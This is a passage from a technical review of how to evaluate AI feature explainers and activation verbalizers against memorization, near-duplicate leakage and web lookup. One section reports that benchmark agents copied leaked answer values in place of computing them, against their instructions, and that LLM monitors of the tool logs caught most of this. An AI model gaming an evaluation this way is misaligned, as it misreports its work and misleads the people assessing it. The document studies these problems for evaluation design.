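Accuracy hardly changed at lower levels of $\alpha$ and fell substantially above 0.7. Haklay and colleagues conclude that memorization alone cannot explain the performance. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out some contribution from memory.

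They note that the flat part of the curve has two possible explanations. Claude may have relied on memory, or it may have found the pattern despite the noise, which could be easy. In one of their examples, head 9.9 puts 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph", who is about to receive something. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, about 0.24 of the weight stays on Joseph and about 0.57 moves to some other token, so that sentence is misleading on its own. But the systems start with results from ten sentences. If each is shuffled differently, the false peak lands somewhere new each time, while the smaller true one is always on the recipient. At 0.9, only about 0.08 stays on Joseph, which is much harder to notice. A system with no memory of the published description could therefore produce a flat curve followed by a drop.

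The drop in accuracy under heavy noise is also ambiguous, because it could occur even if memory had inflated the score on clean evidence. The agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so a model that had memorized the published role might still report what the corrupted results seem to show. Memory could also have helped while the evidence was good, for instance by suggesting which of several plausible readings to prefer, and then stopped helping when the results no longer resembled anything in the paper.

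The experiment lacks a circuit that Claude cannot have read about. An evaluator could apply the same noise levels to a published circuit and an unpublished one of similar difficulty. Skill at interpreting noisy data would help equally with both, so any extra resistance to noise on the published circuit would point to memory. The same comparison works for neurons, using exposed and unexposed features instead of the two circuits and shuffled activations instead of shuffled attention weights.

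Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that does not use the published descriptions. They swap the weights of two heads and record how much the subject model's output changes. Heads with the same function should be interchangeable, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On the GPT-2 Small indirect-object task, the human experts' grouping scored 0.21 and random groupings averaged −0.28. Mistakes in the published labels do not affect this measure, but it cannot detect whether an agent is recalling the published grouping, because an agent that recited the experts' grouping would also score 0.21.

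### How much a model can answer without any evidence

Removing the evidence completely is simpler than adding noise, and researchers in another field have measured how well agents perform without it. In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the numerical results of 20 published astrophysics papers, divided into 111 tasks. They also ran a "no-computation" baseline because the papers were public. In this baseline, agents could not run code and had to submit a best guess for every task. The percentages in the right-hand column cover runs with and without extended reasoning.

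| Model | Ordinary score | Score without running code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8–2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 5.9–6.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 7.6–8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 4.1–5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.0–5.1% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.0–8.3% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 7.1–8.0% |

Ye and colleagues call these memorization rates and believe that leakage is not a concern in their benchmark. The rates are low in absolute terms, but so are the ordinary scores. Without computing anything, o3 and o4-mini could answer about half as much as they did with all their tools, and GPT-5 less than a seventh as much. o3 may have properly computed some of the answers it could also have guessed, so half of its score isn't necessarily false. But the rates differ enough between models to affect a ranking. GPT-5 and o3 are two points apart on the ordinary score, while their memorization rates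 are about six points apart.

Ye and colleagues also warn that contamination could be higher than these rates. A half-remembered result might help an agent recognise the right answer when its own calculation produces several candidates, even if the agent could not state the number outright. Similarly, an explainer that cannot recite a description could still prefer it once the passages suggest it.

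In a no-evidence baseline for features, the explainer would describe a feature from its identifier alone. A correct description would be weaker evidence of memorization than a correct answer on an astrophysics task in ReplicationBench. One of those tasks is to count the stars that meet certain conditions, and the answer, 864,268, is too specific to get by luck. A description such as "names of places" fits many features, so an explainer that has never seen a published description will sometimes guess correctly. The baseline result is therefore informative only when compared with how often guesses succeed.

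### Agents that can look the answer up

An agent with web search can look up published descriptions, which is a bigger concern than whether it remembers them. Haklay and colleagues avoided this problem by using Claude without retrieval, and they note that systems with search would have to account for it. An agent that fetches its activations from Neuronpedia can find the published descriptions on the same site. No cut-off date prevents this, because the agent can find even a description published last week.

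Ye and colleagues normally mask the papers they give to agents by removing values that would reveal the results. When they left the values in, certain agents scored at least 15–20% higher by copying them, although the prompt told the agents to do the computations. The copying often came after several failed attempts. This suggests that lookup would raise scores most on hard features, where an explainer's own work fails. With masking and better prompts, Ye and colleagues found no sign of copying or guessing in their final runs.

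The equivalent for features is to serve activations from a local copy with the description fields deleted, and to block the sites that host descriptions. Descriptions can still appear in search results even if the agent never opens the page, so evaluators should keep complete logs of tool calls and search them for the text of the published descriptions. Ye and colleagues report that a language model prompted to monitor the logs easily catches most cheating, particularly guessed answers.

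Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system that reviews interpretability research by rerunning its code. Ten of the projects it reviewed were attempts by an agent to replicate a published finding. They warn that such an agent may rely on conclusions it has memorized, though they don't measure how often this happens. Their system checks whether the code and results support the conclusion, and when it repeats an experiment, the agent running it is not allowed to read the original report. These checks would expose an agent that reported the published finding even though its experiments had failed, but not one whose experiments worked and whose interpretation of them came from memory.

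### A recall test for feature descriptions

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether language models can recall descriptions of neurons or sparse-autoencoder features. Researchers could model one on the experiments on circuits and astrophysics papers, and it would take little compute because it involves only short questions. Explainers fine-tuned on published descriptions don't need such a test, because their exposure is certain.

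In the simplest version of this check, the evaluator gives the explainer only the subject model's name, the layer and the neuron number, and asks what the neuron responds to. The explainer should have no web access. It should also have to answer even when it is unsure, because an explainer that declines to guess may still have memorized something about the neuron. An evaluator might do this for 400 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons.

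A judge can't easily decide with a yes or no whether an answer matches the published description, because vague answers match almost everything. It is safer to show the judge the published description mixed with 19 others and ask which is closest to the answer. Guessing then succeeds 5% of the time. The other 19 should come from the same layer, because otherwise an explainer could beat 5% just by knowing that early layers generally respond to particular words and later ones to broader subjects.

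With 400 neurons, chance gives 20 correct matches. If the judge finds 34, the rate is 8.5%, and the standard error under pure guessing is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.011$$

so the result is about 3.2 standard errors above chance. That would be good evidence of some recall, even though the explainer would have failed on most of the neurons.

To check the test itself, the evaluator can ask about features that do not exist, assign each one a published description at random, and have the judge choose as before. The judge should pick the assigned description close to 5% of the time. If the rate is clearly higher, the judge or the selection of descriptions is at fault. The evaluator can also compare the explainer's answers about invented and real features. If it describes both as readily and specifically, a fluent answer about a real neuron is not evidence that it remembers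 a published description. The invented identifiers have to be plausible. An explainer may know that GPT-2 XL has only 48 layers without having read any neuron descriptions, so its refusal to describe a neuron in layer 60 is not evidence of whether it remembers them. A made-up dictionary with a realistic name is a better choice.

Asking by passage is closer to a real evaluation. The explainer receives the passages published for a feature, without activations, and has to produce the description published with them. It can guess much more easily in this version, since five passages about football suggest a description about football. The control therefore uses new passages that are not in the release but cover the same subjects. An explainer that recalls the published descriptions would succeed more often with the published passages than with the new ones.

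Repeating a published description's exact wording is stronger evidence that the explainer has read it than agreeing with its general meaning, and repeating its mistakes is the strongest evidence. An explainer that has seen only the passages for OpenAI's "2000" neuron has little reason to add 2001, as the published description does. If it adds 2001 anyway and repeats other published errors, it has almost certainly read the descriptions. An evaluator could collect a few hundred descriptions with specific errors and count how many of those errors the explainer repeats. If it repeats none of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%, because zero events in $n$ trials put the 95% upper limit at about $3/n$.

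The last comparison is between features published before and after the explainer's cut-off. Existing releases allow this comparison for the Mistral model, because its stated cut-off of October 2023 falls between OpenAI's release and Transluce's. If the model recalls descriptions, it should score above the 5% chance level on GPT-2 XL neurons but stay at 5% on Llama-3.1-8B neurons. Both releases could be in Claude Opus 4.1's training data, so testing it requires features published after March 2025. To measure how many points exposure adds to a score, an evaluator also has to vary the evidence the explainer sees, which leads to a two-by-two design.

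A late publication date does not guarantee that a description is new. The same problem arises in gene-set annotation, where language models describe what a group of genes does. *SoftGene* (Ross, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) tests its method partly on gene sets from the Molecular Signatures Database that come from older databases such as KEGG and BioCarta, which date from around 2000. A model could know the description of such a set from the original source, whatever the date of the collection. Neuronpedia also reused existing data when it launched with OpenAI's neuron data. New dictionaries can also rediscover old features. If a 2023 dictionary has a feature for apostrophes, a 2026 dictionary for the same subject model may well have that feature too, with nearly the same description and many of the same top passages.

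A new feature may closely resemble an older one that already has a published description. This matters when a question identifies the feature by passage, because the explainer may remember the older feature. It hardly matters when the question uses the feature's number, which is new and which the explainer cannot have seen. The evaluator should compare each new description with the older ones for the same subject model and drop close matches from the unexposed group. Otherwise both groups will contain some recall, and the difference between them will be too small.

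A positive result by number shows that the explainer has seen the published descriptions, but not that its score is inflated, as long as the real prompts contain no numbers. A positive result by passage is more serious, and the evaluator should then score the explainer again on passages written after its training cut-off. If both results are negative, large-scale recitation is unlikely. A weaker influence is still possible, because a memory too faint to recall on request might still move the explainer towards the published wording when the passages support the same description.

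## Judging explainers that were fine-tuned on published descriptions

Some developers collect thousands of features with published descriptions and fine-tune a language model to write the description when given the feature. These explainers have seen published descriptions by design, so the evaluator needs to know whether the test features are new to them. Leaving the test features out of the training set may not be enough, because dictionaries contain many nearly identical features.

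### How these explainers are built

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2024) is an early example. The researchers wanted a cheap way to describe all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 random neurons, and the researchers kept the candidate with the highest simulation score. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write that description directly from the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. They used the fine-tuned model's descriptions of 8,000 neurons to train a smaller explainer based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

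Choi and colleagues compared their explainers on 2,000 neurons that the explainers had not been trained on, using scoring passages from a separate part of the text. Their simulator had been trained on passages from that same part for about 4,100 neurons, but if the neurons were drawn at random, only about 18 of the 2,000 test neurons would be among those 4,100.

That explainer still reads passages, as an ordinary one does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), the explainer instead receives the feature's direction, a vector as long as the subject model's activations. The vector goes where a word would normally go in a question such as "What does this mean at layer 12?", and the explainer is trained to answer with the feature's description from Neuronpedia. It sees no text that activates the feature, so it has less to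 guess from than a verbalizer that can answer from its own knowledge of a passage.

Training makes this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\big[\log p\big(D(v) \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell\big)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the feature's vector, $\ell$ its layer, $D(v)$ its published description, and $p$ the probability that the explainer gives to that description. $\Pi_\ell$ is a learned matrix that converts the vector to the length of the explainer's activations when the subject model's have a different length. The probability of a description is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a description has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.2 and the loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$.

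Activations do not appear in this loss. Reproducing a wrong description lowers it as much as reproducing a right one.

### Li and colleagues' test

The subject model was Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features per layer. Li and colleagues held out 50 features from each of 31 layers, 1,550 in all, and trained the explainers on the others. To score the explainers, they had GPT-4.1-mini rate how closely each new description agreed with the published one, and converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. They also used simulation scores, which are multiplied by 100 in the table. The last two columns are simulation scores for vectors that are not dictionary features.

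| Source of the description | Agreement | Simulation | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | about 76 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Nearest training feature, any layer | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Nearest training feature, same layer | 53.9 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
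| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Published description | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Training raised Llama's agreement with the published descriptions from 40 to 76, but its simulation score rose only from 36.4 to 45.1. Before training, Llama already reached 84% of the published descriptions' simulation score. Much of what the explainer learned may therefore have been which details Neuronpedia's descriptions mention, how broad they are, and which stock phrases they use. This knowledge helps it match the published text but helps much less with predicting activations.

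Answers that get only the general subject right can also receive high agreement scores. In an example from the judge's instructions, "jazz musicians and concerts" earns four out of five against "references to music", or 75 on the converted scale. When a person compared 100 pairs of outputs, the judge's preference matched theirs exactly in 64. Agreement was about 81% with partial credit for near misses.

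Scoring an explainer by its agreement with published descriptions can also underrate it. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and attributed only about 27% of the failures to the explainer. In 43.5%, the published description was wrong or vague. For example, one feature fires on phrases such as "rather than", which the trained explainer described as comparisons or contrasts, while Neuronpedia's description is "technical terms" about computation. This check covered only the zeros, so finding out how often the explainer had reproduced a published mistake would require a similar sample of perfect scores.

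### What copying would earn

The nearest-neighbour rows show how well an explainer could do by copying. For a test vector $v$, this baseline finds the training feature with the most similar vector and returns its published description unchanged:

$$E_{\text{NN}}(v) = D\big(\arg\max_{v_i \in \text{training set}} \langle v_i, v\rangle\big)$$

The baseline has the same vectors and descriptions as the trained explainer, but it can't write anything new. It scores 58.5 on agreement, which an explainer could therefore match by recognising that a test feature resembles one from training and reusing that feature's description. Trained Llama scores about 17 points higher on agreement and 11 higher on simulation, and copying a single description cannot account for this lead.

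Copying scores 18 points higher than untrained Llama on agreement but almost three points lower on simulation. The judge accepts a neighbour's description because it has the right style and often roughly the right subject, but the description was written for a different feature. Reporting only agreement would make copying look much more useful than it is.

This baseline probably underestimates how well an explainer can do from memory. An explainer that has learned the descriptions of 20 similar features can combine them, and the errors in individual descriptions will partly cancel out. A stronger baseline would be to give an ordinary language model the descriptions of the 20 nearest training features and ask it for the single description that best fits them all.

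### Why a random split leaves near-duplicates

Copying works as well as it does because similar features recur across dictionaries. Many dictionaries describe the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that activations at neighbouring layers are similar, and more so in larger models, because a layer only adds to this total. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells et al., 2024) found groups of features that pass from layer to layer and take up dictionary entries without adding information. Earlier work cited in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) found that most residual-stream features stay relatively unchanged across layers.

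Duplicates also occur between dictionaries. In *Position* (2025), a paper on whether dictionaries are consistent across training runs, researchers matched the features of two independently trained dictionaries and had GPT-4.1 compare their descriptions. Pairs with very similar vectors often had nearly identical descriptions. In one pair, for example, both features responded to phrases about future events.

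Even a single layer of a single dictionary contains closely related features. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two features with similar vectors in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, one for "has" and one for "have". The paper's explainer described both as instances of the verb in contexts suggesting possession or existence. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, the explainer could describe the second by changing a word in the description it had learned for the first.

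Li and colleagues held out only about one feature in 2,600, so if a test feature has a near-duplicate anywhere in the 31 dictionaries, that duplicate is almost certainly in the training set. Their results suggest that near-duplicates are common across layers. Searching all layers for the nearest neighbour gave better descriptions than searching only the right layer (58.5 against 53.9). When they removed the layer number from the explainer's prompt, 77% of the tokens it produced stayed the same, and giving it a wrong layer number changed only slightly more of them.

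The same-layer baseline does not solve this problem, because the trained explainer has still learned from all the other layers, while the baseline can copy only from one. Comparing the explainer with this weaker baseline even makes it look better. The all-layer baseline is the right comparison for held-out features.

Li and colleagues' experiment with smaller training sets is more informative. With only 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the total, Llama reached 71% of its final agreement score, or about 54. Copying reached 55% of its own, or about 32. A test feature with 30 near-duplicates would have at least one of them in so small a training set only

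$$1 - 0.992^{30} \approx 21\%$$

of the time. Near-duplicates therefore cannot explain most of that 54, and the explainer's lead over copying grew from about 17 points to about 22. They may still have contributed to the rise from 54 to 76 as the training set grew, but so would any other benefit of more data.

### Splitting by cluster

A direct solution is to keep similar features on the same side of the split. The evaluator pools the features from every layer and dictionary used in training, groups those that are nearly the same, and assigns whole groups to training or test. The steps are:

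1. Compare every pair of features by the cosine similarity of their vectors. For dictionaries whose vectors are not directly comparable, such as those from different parts of a layer, correlate the features' activations on the same text instead.
2. Choose a threshold from data. At each level of similarity, use one feature's description to predict the other's activations. The threshold belongs where this works no better than it does for random pairs.
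3. Draw the test features at random, and remove from the training set every feature that is above the threshold for any of them.
4. Train the explainer again and compare its score with the score from an ordinary random split of the same size.

Removing neighbours in step 3 is safer than linking similar features into chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, chaining groups all three together, and in a large dictionary this can produce one enormous cluster.

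Retraining can take little compute. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and train only an adapter, a small function that converts the feature's vector before it enters the prompt. This took four to six hours on one GPU for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

An evaluator who can't retrain the explainer can sort the existing test features by their similarity to the closest training feature. Li and colleagues' 1,550 test features could be split into five groups of 310. Their standard errors of about one point on the full set imply about 2.2 points per group, so a ten-point difference between the groups most and least similar to the training features would be clear. Features unlike any in the training set may also be harder to describe, so the evaluator also needs to score the untrained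 model on the same groups. If the trained explainer's advantage over the untrained model disappears in the least similar group, its skill depends on having seen similar features.

A random split is enough for a lab that has described 99% of a dictionary and wants an explainer to describe the rest, because the remaining 1%, like the test set, will contain near-duplicates of training features. The resulting score is misleading as evidence about features unlike any in the training set, or about a new subject model.

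### Vectors that have no published description

Li and colleagues also tested their explainers on full activations and activation differences, which no dictionary contains. A full activation is the complete list of numbers that Llama-3.1-8B computes at a token of ordinary web text. An activation difference is the activation for one sentence minus the activation for another that differs from it in one fact. Neither kind of vector has a published description, and the explainers had trained only on single dictionary features.

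The results are good evidence that the explainer learned more than a list of descriptions. On full activations, trained Llama scored 49.7, compared with 43.3 for the untrained model and 40.7 for the better of the two copying baselines. Trained Llama also scored highest on activation differences, but copying from the same layer came within 3.4 points, so similarity to known features may explain more of that result. A full activation is roughly a sum of dictionary features, so the explainer may succeed by describing the strongest feature it recognises, though it would still have had to extend that skill to a new kind of input.

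Qwen3-8B beat copying by 12 points on held-out features, but on full activations it scored about half as much as copying did. Without this extra test, an evaluator would have called it a success.

Pepper and colleagues have a cleaner control because they trained one of their adapters without any feature descriptions. They collected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on prompts asking about nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics, paired them with Claude's descriptions of the topics, and trained the adapter on these pairs. They tested it on dictionary features from the company Goodfire. A model wrote short texts to fit each description the adapter generated, and the score was the share of these texts that made the feature fire.

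| Trained on | Texts that activated the Goodfire feature |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.4% |
| Wikipedia topics | 47.0% |
| Descriptions from Llama Scope, another dictionary collection | 52.1% |
| Goodfire's own descriptions | 59.2% |

Almost half of the total gain, 10.6 of 22.8 points, came without any feature descriptions, so copying cannot explain that part. The Llama Scope result is harder to interpret than it looks, because both collections describe the same layer of nearly the same model and probably share many features.

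These adapters also had little capacity to memorize. Each multiplies the vector by one number and adds a fixed vector of 4,096 numbers, so it treats every direction alike. A version with 16.8 million parameters did memorize its training data. Its loss on Llama Scope features was 0.64 in training and 1.74 on held-out features, and Pepper and colleagues compare it to a lookup table. The small adapter had a held-out loss of about 1.79 and nearly the same loss in training. A large gap between the two losses is an easily checked sign of memorization, but a small gap does not rule out near-duplicates across the two sets, which would lower both losses.

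### Whether a model explains itself best

Li and colleagues' main claim is that models have "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain its own internals better than another model can. In their test, Llama beat Qwen in all four columns and also beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Exposure to the published descriptions is unlikely to be the reason, since every explainer trained on the same ones. Any exposure before that training could only have favoured Qwen, because Llama-3.1's stated knowledge cut-off is December 2023 and Llama Scope came out in October 2024.

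However, "self-knowledge" may be too strong a term for this advantage. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with very similar activations, explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself, with a simulation score of 44.6. The 70B model's agreement score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained its input matrix to map between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B. The explainer seems to need vectors in a form it can already use, and a closely related model can use them too.

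This matters when someone uses such scores to rank explainers, because a low score can mean that a model describes features badly or only that the vectors come from an unrelated model. With Gemma-2-9B as the subject model, the Llama explainer scored 34.5 for agreement, barely above the 33.1 from copying, while the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57.1.

### When the explainer beats its training descriptions

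Trained Llama's simulation score was 45.1, slightly higher than the 43.3 for the published descriptions it had learned from. Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy data, where the line can be closer to the truth than most of the points. They found an extreme case among Goodfire's features, 51 of which shared the description "The assistant should complete a code snippet". Texts written from that description activated one of these features 2% of the time, while texts written from the adapter's description, about event listeners and callback functions, activated it 100% of the time.

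Li and colleagues trained their simulator on Neuronpedia descriptions, which makes their result harder to interpret. The published descriptions may have an advantage because the simulator was trained on the same kind of text, and a larger one if its training included the test features. But the explainer's score may also be inflated, because the explainer and the simulator learned the same conventions. If Neuronpedia often uses "technical terms" for features that fire on code, the explainer learns to write that phrase for such features, and the simulator learns to predict activity on code when it appears. The score then rises even though a human reader would learn nothing about code from the description.

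Choi and colleagues warned that fine-tuned simulators can learn such patterns, and they checked their own result with another scorer. With the fine-tuned simulator, their automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. With a Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that they had only prompted, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The automated descriptions scored about 11% higher in both cases, so the fine-tuned simulator raised both averages without clearly favouring either set. The evidence for a difference was much weaker with the prompted model, where the p-value was 0.02 rather than $4 \times 10^{-9}$.

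Pepper and colleagues avoided the problem by using scorers that had not trained on any feature descriptions. On Llama Scope features, their best adapter's descriptions and the published ones both had an F1 score of 0.722 at detection. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the adapter's descriptions scored 0.760 and the published ones 0.673, and texts written from the adapter's descriptions also activated the feature more often. So Li and colleagues' simulator does not fully explain the advantage over published descriptions. However, the same Llama model wrote the adapter's descriptions and did the scoring, and it may score more accurately from its own wording than from another model's.

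Published descriptions are also easier to beat than Li and colleagues' name for them, "gold labels", suggests. Neuronpedia's default descriptions are written by GPT-4o-mini, a small model. To compare them with stronger models' descriptions of the same features, He and colleagues measured the share of generated texts that activated the feature. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the default descriptions scored 33.9%, GPT-5's 54.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55.7%. A fine-tuned explainer that beats only the default descriptions may still write worse descriptions than a better model that is simply prompted for them.

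The explainer that He and colleagues trained scored 58.4% there, after two stages of training. They first fine-tuned it on Neuronpedia's descriptions, then had it write several descriptions per feature and trained it to prefer those whose generated texts activated the feature most strongly. On another layer, the version trained only on published descriptions scored lowest on every measure, and the first round of activation feedback added 26 points. One feature's description changed from "references to naval ships and their specifications" to a description of the commissioning and fates of Royal Navy ships, and the share of generated texts that activated the feature rose from none to all. That gain cannot come from published descriptions, because the feedback comes from the subject model's activations. But He and colleagues drew their test features at random and did not compare their explainer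 with a nearest-neighbour baseline, so near-duplicates of the features used in either stage of training could still have made the test easier.

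## Testing whether shared training data stands in for evidence

Even an explainer that has never read a feature description has probably read much of the subject model's training text. This overlap could affect the explainer's descriptions in three ways.

The explainer might recognise the passages in its prompt, for example as part of a software licence it has memorised. It might guess which concepts a model trained on such text would have learned, since five passages about football suggest a football feature even without the activations. It might also add facts that the subject model never learned. Suppose a feature fires on "Lillehammer", "Nagano" and "Albertville" because all three appeared in sports reports in the subject model's training data. An explainer that has learned the cities' history may write "Winter Olympic host cities", although the subject model has not learned that concept.

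Recognising a passage does not raise a simulation score on true activations, because having read a text does not reveal which of its tokens activate a feature. A correct guess, however, receives full credit even if the explainer ignored the activations. An added fact lowers the score only when the test includes a case where the fact leads to a wrong prediction, such as "Sarajevo" if the feature does not fire on that host city. The few random test passages will hardly ever contain such a case, as with the "2000" neuron whose description wrongly added 2001. Guessing is therefore the main concern for simulation scores, and added facts mostly go unnoticed.

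### Answering without the activations

The closest evidence on guessing comes from activation verbalization, in which a describing model, called the verbalizer, receives the subject model's activations and a question, but not the text that produced the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests whether verbalizers need the activations at all.

The tests covered two methods. Patchscopes takes the activation of a single token and inserts it into an untrained verbalizer as it processes a prompt such as "The official currency of x". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations of every token at one layer. In the main tests, the verbalizer started as a copy of the subject model, so the two had the same world knowledge.

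The questions covered six kinds of fact. A text might mention "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the verbalizer had to name the country's currency. For the no-access baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared in its first 20 tokens. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

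| Fact | Examples | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

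LIT did significantly better than the baseline on both athlete categories, which contain two thirds of the examples. If every example counts equally, LIT leads by about 0.71 to 0.66. With the second model, Ministral-8B-Instruct, the baseline is ahead by either average (0.68 to 0.61 across categories). The 20-token limit also puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because chat models often need more tokens to reach the answer.

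The Patchscopes figures are unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation in sequence instead of in parallel on several GPUs, the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The higher average is still well below the baseline, but the 0.11 shift is larger than many published differences.

A verbalizer can therefore do well on this benchmark without revealing what information the subject model contains. LIT must still have used the activations, at least to identify that the text was about New Zealand, because it was not given the text.

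### Recovering the text from the activations

Li and colleagues next checked whether activations contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to answer from its own knowledge. They trained another model on 8.8 million unrelated passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. Given the activations of every token, the model reconstructed the text almost perfectly, scoring 95 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 means identical.

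An ordinary Llama model given the reconstructed text and the question averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. LIT could therefore get its score on these tasks by reading the text off the activations and then answering from memory, though the experiment can't show that it does.

A single activation preserves much less. "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was reconstructed as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and the best BLEU score was 13. Answers based on these poor reconstructions still averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. The scoring also favored Patchscopes. Li and colleagues inserted each activation at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn and counted the question as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. With a single insertion, Patchscopes averaged about 0.1.

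### When the two models know different things

To find out whether the answers came from information in the subject model or in the verbalizer, Li and colleagues needed a subject model trained on facts the verbalizer had not learned. They invented 72 people and gave each a country, a food, a drink, a kind of music, a sport and a board game. They then fine-tuned the subject model on roughly 36,000 texts written by language models, with 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person.

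There were three versions of the facts. In the plausible version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version has people such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball. The subject model then read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for x". The scores below are averages over the six attributes, with Llama models in both roles:

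| Facts taught to the subject model | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subject model had learned the fantasy facts. When Li and colleagues asked it directly, it got between 50% and 92% right, depending on the attribute. Neither verbalization method recovered any of these facts.

The shuffled version gives the clearest sign of substitution. LIT named the country the subject model had been taught in only 3% of cases. For example, the subject model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the verbalizer answered Pakistan. When Li and colleagues instead scored LIT's answers for the same model against the plausible countries, 94% were correct, so scoring by plausibility would have made the method look successful.

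Patchscopes' score of 0.12 on shuffled facts comes mostly from sports and board games, where there are few likely answers and the method gets 32 tries. An ordinary Llama model given 32 tries but no activations scored 0.19 on both attributes, while Patchscopes scored 0.24 and 0.27.

Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch by training the verbalizer on an extended fantasy world with at most ten possible answers per attribute. LIT averaged 0.24 when the subject model had learned that world too. It averaged 0.27 when the subject model was an ordinary Llama that had not learned it, although a faithful verbalizer should then have scored zero. LIT may have learned little more than the possible answers for each attribute.

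These failures were shown only for the two methods tested. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples from a wider mix of tasks. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizer had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, and the prompts did not contain the word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The verbalizer could not have worked out from general knowledge which word a particular model was trained to hint at, so some information came from the activations.

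*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' result as evidence against the more optimistic claims about verbalizers. Natural language autoencoders train without any published descriptions. One model puts an activation into words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from those words. This rewards text that identifies the activation, which is easier than describing it. The paper cites work by Chalnev in which the generated text identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at determining what the activations represented.

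Such verbalizers also make claims that nothing in the text supports. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) measures this by checking how well the context supports each claim. This is useful for catching added facts, but it could also penalise a verbalizer for correctly reporting something the subject model knows and the text doesn't mention, so it needs to be paired with a test like the secret-word one.

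### What carries over to feature descriptions

The equal averages of 0.64 don't carry over to simulation scores, because those scores depend on the subject model's activations, which no amount of training text reveals. In Li and colleagues' six categories, the right answer is a fact about the world that any model trained on enough text can supply.

The control needs changing as well. An ordinary explainer is supposed to read the passages, so the equivalent of a no-access baseline is to keep the passages and remove the activations. This still leaves some evidence, because the passages are in the prompt only because the feature fired strongly on them. Replacing them with random passages removes that too. An evaluator can therefore score three descriptions of each feature:

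- $S_{\text{full}}$, from the top passages with their activations
- $S_{\text{text}}$, from the same passages without activations
- $S_{\text{prior}}$, from random passages without activations

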